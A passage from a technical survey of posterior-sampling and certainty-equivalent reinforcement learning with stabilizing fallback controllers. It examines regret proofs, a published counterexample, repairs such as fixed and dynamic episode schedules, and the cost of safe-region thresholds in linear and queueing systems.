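The proof of Theorem 3 also needs a bound on E[trace M_t] during the actual run, in which the learner and the fallback take turns. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari assert that this bound follows from the condition on the fallback, but that condition describes one action by the learner followed by the fallback alone. If the run starts in R, the condition does imply a bound of tΦ² at step t, because there are at most t possible times for the last step in R and each contributes at most Φ². This bound is enough for the logarithms, because replacing Φ²T with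 Φ²T² at most doubles them.

The factor max(1, Φ²/λ) is less well justified. Its proof assumes that M_t is below Φ² at every step, but an effective fallback guarantees this only on average. Using the limit on h avoids this problem, because no step can add more than H to the model-error sum, however far the state has jumped. With this cap, the same argument still gives a √T bound up to logarithmic factors.

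### How the fallback changes the constants

The fallback affects the bound through Φ, H and B. Φ depends on how far the state can travel after the learner's last action and how quickly the fallback brings it back. Φ appears inside the logarithms and, in the published form, also multiplies √T when Φ² exceeds λ.

H depends on the cost incurred during a long excursion. In the version of the example where the state stays within [−9, 9], with θ = 1.5 and no further noise, the fallback takes the state from 9 to 4.5, 2.25 and 1.125. The three steps outside R have a total cost of 2 × (81 + 20.25 + 5.06), or about 213. After subtracting the normal cost of three steps, H is around 200, so 14 policy changes could add about 2,800 to the bound. A wider safe region would make takeovers rarer, but excursions would start from larger states, which would raise both H and Φ.

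B multiplies √T, so a steep value function raises the bound even as T grows. The value function changes sharply near the edge of R if the fallback has a much higher cost there than the learner's best action. If B must be replaced by a multiple of H, as in the version of the example with smooth noise, the cost of the longest excursion also multiplies √T.

If m = V = C = B = 1 and Φ² = 50, the model-error term is about 10,200 after 10,000 steps, or just over 1 per step. That is a loose guarantee for a system whose best average cost is between 1 and 3. After a million steps, the term is about 0.12 per step. These figures are upper limits, not predictions of the algorithm's performance, but they show that the rate gives little information about short runs.

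### The web-server experiment

Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari tested Lazy PSRL on a simulated Apache web server. The state is the server's processor load and memory use, measured as deviations from a normal operating point. The controller sets how long an idle connection stays open and how many processes may run at once. The simulation uses a quadratic cost and a linear model that Hellerstein and colleagues fitted to a real server in 2004.

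The experiments compared Lazy PSRL with OFULQ, an optimistic algorithm that keeps a set of plausible models and acts on the one with the lowest achievable cost. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with 10 repetitions of each experiment. Lazy PSRL had slightly higher regret than OFULQ when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the value measured on the real server, and lower regret when it was 1.0. The paper's explanation is that more noise enlarges the set of plausible models, which makes OFULQ's search for the best one harder. That search is also slow. In the plots, Lazy PSRL completes its 1,000 steps in under half a second, while the time axis for OFULQ extends to 25 seconds.

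The experiment tests posterior sampling without the override. In the published version, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari state that they used no stabilizing controller and that the experiment goes beyond the theory. They add that the server is stable without any control, so a fallback was less likely to be needed. The fitted model is also stable, with eigenvalues of about 0.65 and 0.52, so deviations shrink by roughly a third or more per step if the controller does nothing. The prior was a standard normal distribution, for which no single fallback could meet the theorem's condition.

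The published version adds a queueing experiment in which Lazy PSRL had a lower average cost than the optimistic algorithm UCRL. The queue holds at most 99 customers, which bounds the state, so this test does not need a fallback either.

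## Does the proof hold, and what has repaired it?

The published proof does not hold as written. To bound the regret, it replaces the true system's best average cost J(Θ*) with the sampled model's J(Θ̃_t) at every step. Osband and Van Roy showed that this replacement is invalid when the data determine how long the learner keeps each model.

At the moment of a draw, the replacement is fine, because J(Θ̃) and J(Θ*) then have the same expected value. The proof needs this for a sum over time, however, and an episode of L steps contributes

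E[L · (J(Θ̃) − J(Θ*))].

The expected value is zero if the learner knows L when it draws a model. Under Lazy PSRL's rule, L depends on the states visited after the draw, and those depend on both the true system and the drawn model. If the learner tends to keep some kinds of wrong model longer than others, the expected value is generally not zero. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari condition on the history at the last draw before step t, but that history does not determine whether the learner will still be using the same model at step t.

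### A counterexample with one state

The counterexample that Osband and Van Roy give has one state and one action, and uses rewards instead of costs. The reward is either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, with equal probability. The learner draws one of these two models and keeps it until its total reward reaches 1 or 1,000 steps have passed. Over T = 1,000 steps, there are four equally likely cases:

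| True reward | Drawn reward | Steps with the wrong model | Sum of true minus drawn reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

If the true reward is 1 and the learner has drawn 0, the first reward triggers a new draw, which is correct because the posterior is now certain. If the true reward is 0 and the learner has drawn 1, the first reward also settles the matter, but the learner keeps the wrong model for all 1,000 steps. The expected sum is (1 − 1,000)/4, or −249.75, where the proof's reasoning gives 0. (Osband and Van Roy print the sum as more than 249, with the opposite sign.)

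How much the mistake matters depends on the sign of the sum. Here the true regret is lower than the quantity the proof bounds, so an upper bound would still hold. If the learner instead redrew after the first reward of 0, the sum would be +249.75, and the proof would omit a positive term. In both versions the regret is zero because there is only one action. The counterexample therefore refutes the proof but does not disprove Theorem 2, which remains a conjecture, and Theorem 3 remains one with it.

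Lazy PSRL would not fail on this system, because with one state and one action, V_t grows by the same amount at every step and the learner would redraw on a fixed timetable. In the running example, the timetable depends on the data. Suppose the learner uses the gains from the Riccati equation and V_t is 100 at a draw, so that the episode lasts until the squared states add up to 100. If the true θ is 0.5 and the learner has drawn 1.5, the squared state averages about 1.4 in the overridden system, and the episode lasts about 70 steps. If the true θ is 1.5 and the learner has drawn 0.5, the average is about 2.8, and the episode lasts about 36 steps. Models that overestimate the best cost therefore stay in use longer, and the proof leaves out a positive term.

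That term may still be small. Noise keeps the average squared state at 1 or more, so V_t grows at least in proportion to t. A draw made around step t therefore misses θ by roughly 1/√t. The best average cost changes smoothly with θ, so its value at the draw is off by a similar amount. These errors add up to at most a constant multiple of √T, whatever the episode lengths. This is only a sketch, and it assumes a single unknown coefficient. When θ and b are both unknown, the data may not accumulate in every direction.

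The same mistake seems to occur a second time in the proof, in a place Osband and Van Roy do not discuss. The concentration condition bounds the expected parameter error at a draw. The proof then sums these errors over all steps, which weights each error by the length of its episode, and that length can depend on the error. A repair has to address both places.

### Gaps that the override adds

Theorem 3 also has problems of its own. The ones below are inferences from the published proofs and do not come from Osband and Van Roy.

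The condition on the fallback covers only a single takeover, but the learner can leave R again after each return. Suppose that any action by the learner takes the state out of R, and that the fallback brings it back with probability 1/2 at each step and would then keep it there. Let trace M be 0 in R and 1 on the first step outside, and let it double on each further step outside. After a single takeover, the probability that the state is still outside R halves at each step while trace M doubles, so the expected value of trace M stays at 1 and the condition holds with Φ² = 1. But in a full run, the state is in R about a third of the time, and each past visit to R adds 1 to the current expected value. After 10,000 steps, the expected value of trace M is more than 3,000.

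This growth stays within the limit of tΦ² derived earlier, so it does not change the √T rate if the value function is bounded. However, it shows that the constant bound asserted in the proof fails. Requiring the expected total of trace M over an excursion to be finite restores the bound. A condition on return times can ensure this if it also limits how large the state becomes before it returns, as drift conditions do. The running example meets such a condition. If the learner's actions lie between −3 and 3, each step of the fallback brings the expected square of the state to a quarter of its previous value, plus 1, and E[x_t²] stays below 50 throughout the run.

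The factor max(1, Φ²/λ) relies on a limit on M at every step, but capping each step's model error at H removes the need for this limit. In the running example, the information factor x_t²/V_t exceeds 1 only when a step more than doubles V_t. This can happen only about log₂(V_T/V) times, so with the cap those steps together add only a logarithmic term.

This argument fails for quadratic costs because no finite H bounds the value function, with or without the override. With θ = 1.5 and no override, for example, h(x) = Px² is 263 at x = 10 and 26,300 at x = 100. The 2014 proof of the corollary for linear systems includes checks of the smoothness and concentration conditions but not of the condition on the value function. Without H, the proof does not bound the cost of a policy change or of a single large jump. The linear-quadratic problem therefore needs a different proof that bounds the largest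 state.

### Redrawing on a fixed timetable

One way to repair the replacement is to choose the episode lengths before the run. Osband and Van Roy suggest using a natural period where there is one, such as a day for a power plant. Making the episodes progressively longer avoids incurring the loss from a policy change at regular intervals forever. *Posterior Sampling for Large Scale Reinforcement Learning*, which Abbasi-Yadkori co-wrote, acknowledges the gap in the earlier proof and introduces DS-PSRL, a version of posterior sampling that redraws at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, or 14 times in 10,000 steps. Because this schedule doesn't depend on the data, J(Θ̃_t) and J(Θ*) have the same expected value at every step.

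The theorem for DS-PSRL allows infinitely many states but only one unknown parameter, θ. It assumes that the value function lies between 0 and H, and that for every state and action,

‖p(· | x, a, θ) − p(· | x, a, θ̃)‖₁ ≤ C|θ − θ̃|.

The left side is the total difference between the two distributions of the next state. The posterior must also concentrate. If N is one plus the number of steps before a draw, then N times the expected squared error of that draw must be at most C′ log T. The regret is then at most of order

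C · H · √(C′T) · log T.

In the proof, a parameter error adds at most C·H times its size to the regret at each step. After N − 1 steps of data, the error is roughly 1/√N, and the next episode lasts at most 2N steps, so that episode adds a multiple of √N to the regret. These amounts grow geometrically from one episode to the next, so the last few make up most of the total. The proof does not require a bound on M or on the steepness of the value function.

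The theorem can cover p′ when the states are bounded, although it is not stated for fallbacks. In the running example with Gaussian noise, the two next-state distributions differ by up to about 0.8 · |x| · |θ − θ̃|, so no single C works for every x, even with the override. In the version with bounded noise that has a smooth density, the state stays within [−9, 9], a finite C exists, and h′ is bounded. The posterior should also concentrate, because the noise keeps supplying data about θ. If it does, and if the learner plans for p′ with the executed action's loss, DS-PSRL has √T regret, up to logarithmic factors, against the best controller of p′. This would be a valid counterpart to Theorem 3, though only for one unknown coefficient.

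The fallback is more useful under a fixed timetable, because the learner cannot drop a bad model early. In the original system with θ = 1.5, a learner that drew the gain of 0.27 at step 32 would keep it until step 64, and the state would grow about 750-fold. Lazy PSRL would redraw much sooner, because large states quickly increase V_t. In the overridden system, the fallback limits this growth under either rule.

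Keeping a policy for a long time can also help. *Posterior Sampling for Large Scale Reinforcement Learning* tested DS-PSRL on RiverSwim, a chain of states in which an agent swims with or against a current. In one test, two candidate models were identical near the start but led to policies that moved in opposite directions there. A learner that drew a new model at every step did much worse than DS-PSRL because it changed direction before reaching the states where the models differed. But in a linear-quadratic test with two state variables, drawing a new model at every step worked well.

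### Limiting each episode by the length of the last one

The learner can also keep a data-dependent rule if it adds a limit on episode length that is known in advance. *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues, 2017) does this for systems with finitely many states and actions. Its algorithm, Thompson sampling with dynamic episodes (TSDE), redraws when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, or when the current episode is one step longer than the previous one.

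The length L_k of episode k is unknown when the episode starts, but it cannot exceed L_{k−1} + 1, which is known. Since costs are not negative, it follows that

E[L_k · J(Θ̃_k)] ≤ E[(L_{k−1} + 1) · J(Θ̃_k)] = E[(L_{k−1} + 1) · J(Θ*)].

The equality is valid because the learner already knows L_{k−1} when it makes the draw. The right-hand side, summed over the episodes, exceeds T·E[J(Θ*)] by at most one J(Θ*) per episode. With costs between 0 and 1, the repair therefore adds at most the expected number of episodes to the regret. In the one-state counterexample, the extra rule would end the first episode after two steps and change the sum from −249.75 to −0.25.

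The price is more frequent policy changes. If no episode ends early, the lengths are 2, 3, 4 and so on, which makes about 140 episodes in 10,000 steps, ten times as many as under the doubling timetable. The number of episodes grows like √T up to logarithms, so the rate survives. For S states, A actions and value functions between 0 and H, Ouyang and colleagues prove a regret bound of

(H + 1)√(2SAT log T) + 49HS√(AT log(AT)).

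This theorem covers p′ when the states and actions are finite, because p′ is then another finite Markov decision process. Every overridden system in the prior's support must be weakly communicating, meaning some policy can reach any state from any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The value functions of these systems must also all stay below a common H.

The same rule appears to repair Theorem 3 for continuous states too, though this is an inference from the two proofs and not a published result. If Lazy PSRL also redraws whenever an episode becomes one step longer than the last, the displayed inequality repairs the replacement of J(Θ*). The same reasoning applies to the squared parameter errors because they are also nonnegative. If the doubling rule ends an episode D times, there are at most about √(2(D + 1)T) episodes in total. Since D grows only logarithmically,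 the policy changes add at most a multiple of H√T, up to logarithms. Theorem 3's other conditions, including the bounded value function, are still necessary. In the bounded version of the running example, where H is around 200, 140 policy changes could add 28,000 to the bound over 10,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for 14 changes.

Adler and Subramanian adapted TSDE to countably infinite state spaces, such as queues of unlimited length. The override could help provide the stability they assume. If R contains finitely many states, the fallback controls the queue in all other states, whichever model the learner has drawn. One would still have to check their other conditions for p′.

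### Linear systems without a fallback

*Learning-based Control of Unknown Linear Systems with Thompson Sampling* (Ouyang, Gagrani and Jain, 2017) uses the same limit on episode length for the linear-quadratic regulator. Its other rule triggers a new draw when the determinant of the posterior covariance has halved, which corresponds to det V_t doubling. The proof uses X_T, the size of the largest state up to step T. A policy change adds to the regret at most a multiple of X_T², which takes the place of H. X_T² also replaces the missing pointwise limit on M.

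This works only if X_T stays small. Ouyang and colleagues assume that every gain the learner might draw stabilizes the true system with a margin, meaning that all eigenvalues of the resulting matrix have absolute value at most a fixed δ below 1. They then bound the regret by a multiple of √T · (1 − δ)^(−2.5), up to logarithms. In the running example, restricting θ to [0.9, 1.5] would meet the condition with δ ≈ 0.96, but (1 − δ)^(−2.5) would be about 3,600. With the full range [0.5, 1.5], the condition fails. In simulations by Ouyang and colleagues, regret still grew more slowly than T when the prior allowed gains that violated the condition.

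The proof also contains an error when the state has more than one dimension. It uses the largest eigenvalue as a limit on how much a matrix can lengthen a vector in one step. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, yet it takes the vector (0, 1) to (10, 0.5). Its powers shrink every vector only from the eighth power on. If the learner changed its gain every few steps, the initial growth from each gain could add to the growth from the last.

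Gagrani and colleagues solved this by setting a minimum episode length. Write G(φ) for the optimal gain in model φ, with u = G(φ)x, and let A_θ and B_θ be the matrices of system θ. They require constants α ≥ 1 and δ < 1 such that

‖(A_θ + B_θG(φ))^t‖ ≤ αδ^t

for all θ and φ in the allowed set and all t ≥ 1. Each gain may let the state grow at first, by a factor of up to αδ, but the growth must then die out. The minimum episode length is log α / log(1/δ), rounded up, so that every episode outlasts its own growth phase. With α = 20 and δ = 0.5, this is 5 steps. For n state variables and m control inputs, the regret is at most of order (n + m)√(nT), up to logarithms. The limit L_k ≤ L_{k−1} + 1 still holds, so the repair of the replacement carries over.

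These theorems do not cover p′. The fallback in the example is linear, but the switch at the edge of R makes the overridden system nonlinear, so the Riccati equation no longer gives its best controller or its value function. The theorems also assume that the system is stable under every gain the learner might draw, in which case no fallback is needed to keep the state under control.

### Bounding the states directly

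Flynn and colleagues bound the visited states without a fallback or an assumption about stable gains. They use a Gaussian-process prior, which treats the mean next state f(x, a) as a random smooth function of the state and action. The system restarts after every H steps (H is a number of steps here, not a bound on the value function). The learner therefore knows each episode's length in advance, so the replacement is valid.

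Their proof bounds the states step by step within each episode. If the current state lies in a ball of radius r and the actions are bounded, the next mean cannot exceed the largest value of f over that ball and the allowed actions. For a Gaussian process whose variance has a fixed upper limit, this largest value typically grows only like √(log r). A single radius of order √(log T) therefore covers all the visited states with probability at least 1 − 2/T. The constants are large. For two state variables, two control inputs, noise and prior variances of 1 and a standard smooth kernel, the radius is about 1,140 for T = 10,000 and 1,350 for T = 1,000,000. Because rewards are bounded, the runs that leave the ball add only a constant to the expected regret.

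The bound on the states holds for any algorithm, including one that a fallback sometimes overrides, as long as the fallback's actions are also bounded. The regret bound should also carry over to p′, for two reasons. If the learner and the comparator both have to use π_stab outside R, the drawn and true models still have the same distribution at each restart. The model errors also depend only on executed actions. Flynn and colleagues do not state this extension.

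Their prior, however, puts an upper limit on the variance, which excludes the systems for which a fallback matters most. Under that limit, the mean next state has the same typical size from x = 1,000 as from x = 1, so a large state tends to come back by itself within a step. In the running example, the mean next state without control is θx, which grows in proportion to x. The Gaussian-process version of this system uses a linear kernel, whose variance has no upper limit. Flynn and colleagues warn that the radius could then grow exponentially, and expect a comparable result to require restricting the algorithm to stabilizing policies.

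## What does the override cost against the best controller of the original system?

The regret bounds so far compare the learner with the best controller of p′, which the fallback also overrides. Someone deciding whether to install a fallback needs a different comparison, with the best controller of p, which keeps control everywhere. Write J* for the best average cost of the original system and J′ for the best average cost of the overridden one, counting the loss of the executed action in both. Subtracting and adding T·J′ gives

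E[Σ ℓ(x_t, a_t)] − T·J* = (E[Σ ℓ(x_t, a_t)] − T·J′) + T·(J′ − J*).

The bracketed term is the regret in Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari's theorem for p′, and a good learner can keep it to about √T. The last term depends only on the system, the safe region and the fallback. It can't be negative, because the override only removes choices. If R is fixed and J′ is larger than J*, regret against the original optimum grows in proportion to T, however well the learner does inside R. For Bayes regret, the gap is averaged over the prior. The linear term remains even if the comparator is the Bayes-optimal controller of p, as long as that controller's average cost approaches J*.

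The gap is zero if the optimal controller never leaves R, as in the coin-flip example, or if the fallback chooses the optimal action outside R. Gaussian noise eventually pushes the state out of any bounded region, so in the running example the gap is zero only if the fallback is optimal outside R. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive safety filter causes no long-run loss in performance, but it compares against the best safe policy rather than the best controller of the original system.

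### The price of a takeover

Take θ = 1 in the running example, where P = J* = 1.618, K = P/(1 + P) = 0.618 and P² = 1 + P. Suppose that a controller takes some action u in state x and acts optimally afterwards. Its expected cost exceeds the optimal one by

x² + u² + P(x + u)² − Px² = (1 + P)(u + Kx)².

Expanding both sides confirms this. The u² and xu terms match directly, and the x² terms match because (1 + P)K² = P²/(1 + P) = 1. Over a long run, the Px² terms cancel from one step to the next, so the average cost of any stable policy is J* plus the long-run average of (1 + P)(u + Kx)².

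The fallback applies u = −x, so the excess over the optimal action is 2.618 × 0.382² × x², or 0.382x². For a takeover at x = 3, this is about 3.4.

Now let R = [−r, r], and consider the policy that uses K inside R and leaves the rest to the fallback. Its extra cost per step is

0.382 · E[x²; |x| > r],

where the expectation counts x² only at steps outside R. Since this policy is available in the overridden system, J′ − J* can't be larger than that.

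The distribution of x is simplest without switching. Under K alone, x_{t+1} = 0.382x_t + w_t, so x is normal with variance 1/(1 − 0.382²) = 1.171 and standard deviation 1.082. The fallback moves the mean of the next state to 0 instead of 0.382x, which makes large states rarer. Using the distribution without switching therefore overstates the extra cost, and the result is still an upper bound. With z = r/1.082, φ the standard normal density and Q(z) the probability of exceeding z,

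E[x²; |x| > r] = 2 × 1.171 × (zφ(z) + Q(z)).

For r = 2, z is 1.848, φ(z) is 0.0723 and Q(z) is 0.0323. The expectation is 0.388, and the extra cost is at most 0.382 × 0.388 = 0.148 per step, or 9% of the optimal cost. For r = 4, z is 3.697, the expectation is 0.0040, and the extra cost is at most 0.0015.

A policy that steers further from the edge while inside R might do better, but the noise limits how much it can reduce the extra cost. Under any policy, the next state is a mean m plus standard normal noise, and the expected squared state, counting only states outside R, is smallest when m = 0. The extra cost is therefore at least 0.382 × 2(rφ(r) + Q(r)), which is 0.100 for r = 2.

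| Threshold r | Steps outside R under K alone | J′ − J* is at least | J′ − J* is at most | Total over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0.306 | 0.374 | 3,060 to 3,740 |
| 2 | 6.5% | 0.100 | 0.148 | 1,000 to 1,480 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.011 | 0.024 | 110 to 240 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.0004 | 0.0015 | 4 to 15 |

After 10,000 steps √T is 100, and at r = 2 the override adds at least ten times that much regret. The regret it adds at r = 4 is negligible at that point, but the linear term overtakes √T somewhere between about 430,000 and 5.3 million steps.

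The same formula works for other values of θ, with the matching P and K. The coefficient of x² is 1.15 at θ = 0.5, 0.38 at θ = 1 and 0.03 at θ = 1.5, where the optimal gain of 1.09 is close to the fallback's gain of 1. The override therefore adds more cost on systems that have less need of it. At θ = 0.5 and r = 2, it adds at least 0.30 per step to a best cost of 1.13. Averaged over a uniform prior on [0.5, 1.5], the extra cost is at least 0.11 per step, so with this region and this fallback, every learner's Bayes regret against J(Θ) grows at least that fast, apart from a bounded start-up term.

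### Queues

Researchers on queueing networks have analysed the same trade-off in a much more general setting. The state is a list of queue lengths, the action decides which queues to serve or where to send new arrivals, and the cost is the total number of packets waiting. One good fallback is MaxWeight, a scheduling rule that stabilizes a network whenever any policy can, without knowing the arrival rates (Walton and Xu, 2021, *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues*). However, it may leave packets waiting much longer than necessary.

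*RL-QN* has the learner plan in a truncated model where each of the D queues has a buffer of size U and drops any packets that exceed it. The real queues can still grow without limit. In episode k, the algorithm takes random exploratory actions with probability ℓ/√k, for a constant ℓ. Otherwise it estimates the truncated model, computes the best policy for it and uses that policy while the queues are short. A known stabilizing policy π_0 acts in all other states.

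The analysis relies on Lyapunov functions, which assign each state a non-negative number that grows with the queues. The drift of such a function is its expected change over one step. Writing Q_max for the longest queue, *RL-QN* assumes the following:

- Under π_0, some function no larger than aQ_max^α has a drift of at most −ε_0 whenever Q_max is above a fixed level.
- Under the best policy of the truncated model, some function of order Q_max^β has a drift of at most −ε·Q_max^(β−1) whenever Q_max is above a fixed level, with the same constants for every U.
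- Some policy can get from any state of the truncated model to any other in an expected time of at most a constant times their distance to the power γ.
- A sufficiently small error in the estimated transition probabilities leaves the best policy unchanged.

The second assumption makes exits rare. The β-th root of the function changes by at most some V per step and, when the queues are long, falls on average by at least a fixed amount, again written ε. Its long-run average change must be zero, so the falls at high levels must balance rises from just below. The probability of being above a given level is therefore at most V/(V + ε) times the probability of being above a level 2V lower. Applying this bound about U/(2V) times, from the edge of the region down, shows that the probability of being at the edge decreases exponentially as U grows.

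*RL-QN* writes this probability as order exp(−U), which omits a system-dependent constant in the exponent. With V = 1 and ε = 0.1, the argument gives a decay of only exp(−0.048U), which is still about 0.008 at U = 100. Heavily loaded networks have small ε, so they need much larger regions.

An excursion, in turn, has a cost that grows only polynomially. The function for π_0 starts at no more than aU^α and falls by at least ε_0 per step on average, so the expected length of an excursion is at most aU^α/ε_0. Each queue can grow by at most W per step in the meantime, which makes the total cost depend on the expected length and the expected squared length. The paper's bound is 2a²D·U^(2α+1)/ε_0². Multiplying the cost of an excursion by the probability of reaching the edge, and adding similar terms for the time spent inside, gives an average backlog within

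constant × U^(1 + max(2α, γ)) / exp(U)

of the original system's optimum. With α = 2, γ ≤ 4 and all constants set to 1, this is 4.5 for U = 10 and 0.007 for U = 20.

### A gap in the excursion bound

Judging from the published proof, the step from the expected length to the expected squared length seems to need a stronger fallback than the first assumption guarantees. Suppose a single queue moves up or down by one packet per step, and its mean change at length x under π_0 is −1/x. The function x² then has a drift of 2x·(−1/x) + 1 = −1, so the assumption holds. But the long-run probability of length x falls only like 1/x², so the average length, which sums x·(1/x²), is infinite. Even if a better action exists and the learner uses it below U, excursions above U have infinite expected cost for every U.

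A stronger drift condition closes the gap. *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano, 2024) requires a fallback whose Lyapunov function Φ has a drift of at most −(1 + total backlog) outside a finite set of states. If R contains that set, adding up the drifts over an excursion shows that the expected sum of the total backlog during it is at most the expected value of Φ at its start. This bound is of order U² when Φ is quadratic. MaxWeight and Backpressure, its counterpart for networks in which packets pass through several nodes, both meet this kind of condition, so the objection matters little for the usual fallbacks.

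Wigmore and Modiano's group train a neural network inside a finite region and fall back on the known policy outside it. They prove that the combination is stable for any finite region and any network weights. Their bound on policy improvement compares two policies that share the same region and fallback, so it applies to progress towards J′ and does not limit J′ − J*.

The theorem in *RL-QN* addresses J′ − J* but gives little information about the learning term. It covers the average backlog within an episode as episodes grow longer, and the paper only conjectures the same bound for the average over the whole run. With high probability, the algorithm finds the truncated model's best policy after finitely many episodes, but the bound on the number of episodes is enormous. If ten successful exploration episodes are needed, the bound contains the factorial of 24, about 6 × 10²³.

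### What the queueing simulations found

The simulations in *RL-QN* suggest that a small region is often enough. In the simplest, one server divides its time between two queues, and the fallback always serves the longer one. The learned policy had an average backlog of 2.38 with U = 5 and 2.24 with both U = 10 and U = 20. With U = 8, the backlog was 23.1% lower than under the fallback alone, and the policy took 1.17 times as long to compute. With ten queues, the average backlog was 7.6 under the fallback, 7 under the learned policy with U = 5, and about 6, close to the optimum, with U above 10.

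A 2 × 2 network switch shows how the result depends on the fallback's quality. The fallback connects inputs to outputs to serve the largest total backlog. With U = 5 and uneven traffic, the learned policy did better than this fallback. Under heavy, even traffic, the two performed about the same because the fallback is already close to optimal, so J′ is close to J* for any region.

### How the loss falls with the threshold in linear systems

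For linear systems, Lu and Mo prove how the cost of their timed fallback, with dwell time t, depends on M, which is how far the actions of the learned gain K_1 and the fallback gain K_0 must differ to trigger a takeover. In the running example with θ = 1 and K_1 optimal, the actions differ by 0.382|x|, so r = 4 corresponds to M = 1.53.

When K_1 is stabilizing and the noise is Gaussian, switching to the fallback K_0 raises the average cost by at most order t^(1/4)·exp(−cM²). This bound holds if the threshold M is large enough and t is long enough for the same quadratic Lyapunov function to shrink both under one step of K_1 and under t steps of K_0. The proof bounds the probability that the state is large enough to trigger the fallback, then combines this with a bound on the state's fourth moment. The constant c is inversely proportional to the squared size of K_1 − K_0, because the more the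 two gains differ, the smaller the state at which they reach M.

This guarantee is conservative. In the example, the bound with the printed constant decays like about exp(−0.009r²), while the formula for the extra cost falls roughly like exp(−0.43r²). The guarantee also measures the extra cost relative to using K_1 without interruption, which matches J* only if K_1 is the optimal gain. Any error in K_1 adds a loss that no choice of threshold can remove.

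For noise with heavier tails, where Lu and Mo assume only a finite fourth moment, their bound falls more slowly, like t^(1/4)/M. The example shows why the decay is polynomial. Whenever |x| > r, x² is at most x⁴/r², so the extra cost is at most 0.382·E[x⁴]/r². If E[x⁴] is 10, the threshold r must be about 50 for this bound to guarantee an extra cost of at most 0.0015, compared with 4 for Gaussian noise.

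They tested the rule on a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard simulated chemical plant, with eight state variables and four inputs. The plant is stable without control, so the fallback is to do nothing. The switch prevented runaway growth under a slightly destabilizing gain, which alone would make the state grow by about 1% per step in the long run. To measure the loss, they set K_1 to the optimal gain and t to 10, then raised M from 0.4 to 3.1, averaging 10⁵ runs of 1,000 steps at each value of M.

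A straight line on a log-log plot represents a power law, and the relative loss fell faster than that over this range. Lu and Mo mistakenly describe such a line as exponential convergence and take the curve as confirmation of the super-exponential rate, but only the proof supports that stronger claim.

### Why not make the safe region very wide?

A bad policy can raise the cost more when the region is wide. In the earlier example, the learner keeps the gain of 0.27 when the true θ is 1.5. If r is large compared with the noise, the state grows past r, the fallback halves it, and it grows again, so it keeps moving between about 0.5r and 1.23r. The same argument as before bounds the expected square of the state by about 9.5 for r = 2, 34 for r = 4 and 205 for r = 10. Lu and Mo prove more generally that for any K_1, however bad, the average cost is at most a constant plus a multiple of M². While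 K_1 is in control, its action differs from the fallback's by less than M, so the system behaves as if the fallback were in control with an extra bounded disturbance.

For θ = 1.5, their formula gives a bound of about 49M² + 47 per step. With the gain of 0.27 and r = 2, M is 1.47 and the bound is about 154, although the cost can't exceed about 19.

The extent of this damage depends on when the learner redraws. Under Lazy PSRL's doubling rule, larger states end the episode sooner, so only the overshoot in the last step grows with r. Under the fixed timetable, which keeps the bad gain from step 32 to step 64, the bound on the expected sum of squared states is about 300 for r = 2 and 6,600 for r = 10.

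Width also makes learning harder, because the algorithm in *RL-QN* must sample every action in every state of its truncated model. Two queues with U = 20 have 441 states, while ten queues with U = 10 have about 26 billion. In the ten-queue simulation, the learner avoided this problem by using the known fact that the best policy serves the non-empty queue with the highest service rate, so it had to estimate only ten rates.

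Neural networks have a related problem, which Wigmore and colleagues call the extrapolation loop. In a state unlike any it was trained on, a network tends to choose a poor action, which leads to even less familiar states. A finite region stops the loop, but a wider region means the loop can run longer before the fallback takes over.

### Letting the threshold grow

A threshold that grows over time can avoid much of this trade-off. The region is narrow at the start, when bad draws are likely, and widens as the learner's estimates improve. In the example with θ = 1, let

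r_t = √(2.34 · log t),

where 2.34 is twice the variance of x under the optimal gain. With this choice, φ(z) is 0.4/t, so the extra cost at step t is of order √(log t)/t and the total over T steps grows only like (log T)^(3/2). The same upper bound as before gives these totals for a controller that uses K inside the region:

| Threshold | Extra cost over 10,000 steps | Extra cost over 1,000,000 steps |
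|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1,000 to 1,480 | 100,000 to 148,000 |
| Fixed at 4 | 4 to 15 | 430 to 1,500 |
| √(2.34 · log t) | at most 11 | at most 19 |

The growing threshold reaches only 4.6 after 10,000 steps and 5.7 after a million. A bad gain therefore adds at most a multiple of log t to the regret at each step, so total regret can stay within √T even with many such steps. A designer who knows T in advance could instead fix the threshold at its final value, but the region would then be wider from the start.

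The factor 2.34 depends on the noise and on θ, which the learner may not know. A threshold proportional to log t works without that knowledge because it eventually exceeds any multiple of √(log t). Some learners of linear systems with proven √T regret use a logarithmic schedule. But a moving threshold makes p′ change over time, so a theorem for one fixed overridden system no longer applies directly.

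Under heavy-tailed noise, the threshold r has to grow faster. If the extra cost falls only like 1/r², r must grow like t^(1/4) to keep the total near √T. A bad gain drawn at step t can then add a cost of order √t per step, so the learner has to draw bad gains much less often than under Gaussian noise.

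## How do learners of linear systems use a fallback and still reach square-root regret?

Several learners for the linear-quadratic problem use a threshold that grows over the run, and their regret bounds compare them with the best controller for the original system. Most use certainty equivalence rather than posterior sampling. A certainty-equivalent learner estimates the system by least squares and applies the gain that would be optimal if the estimate were exact.

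Lu and Mo analyse one such controller in their 2023 paper. The system is x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k with Gaussian noise, and both A and B are unknown. They assume that the system is stable without control, so the fallback is to do nothing. This also covers any system with a known stabilizing gain K_0, because one can build K_0 into the system and let u_k stand for the learner's departure from it. At each step k, the controller does the following:

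1. Estimate A and B from the data so far, solve the Riccati equation for the gain K̂_k, and propose the input K̂_k x_k.
2. If the timer is at zero and neither the proposed input nor the gain has a norm above log k, apply the proposed input.
3. If the timer is at zero and either norm is above log k, apply no input and set the timer to log k, rounded down.
4. If the timer is running, apply no input and reduce the timer by one.
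5. In every case, add probing noise of k^(−1/4)·v_k, where v_k is standard normal.

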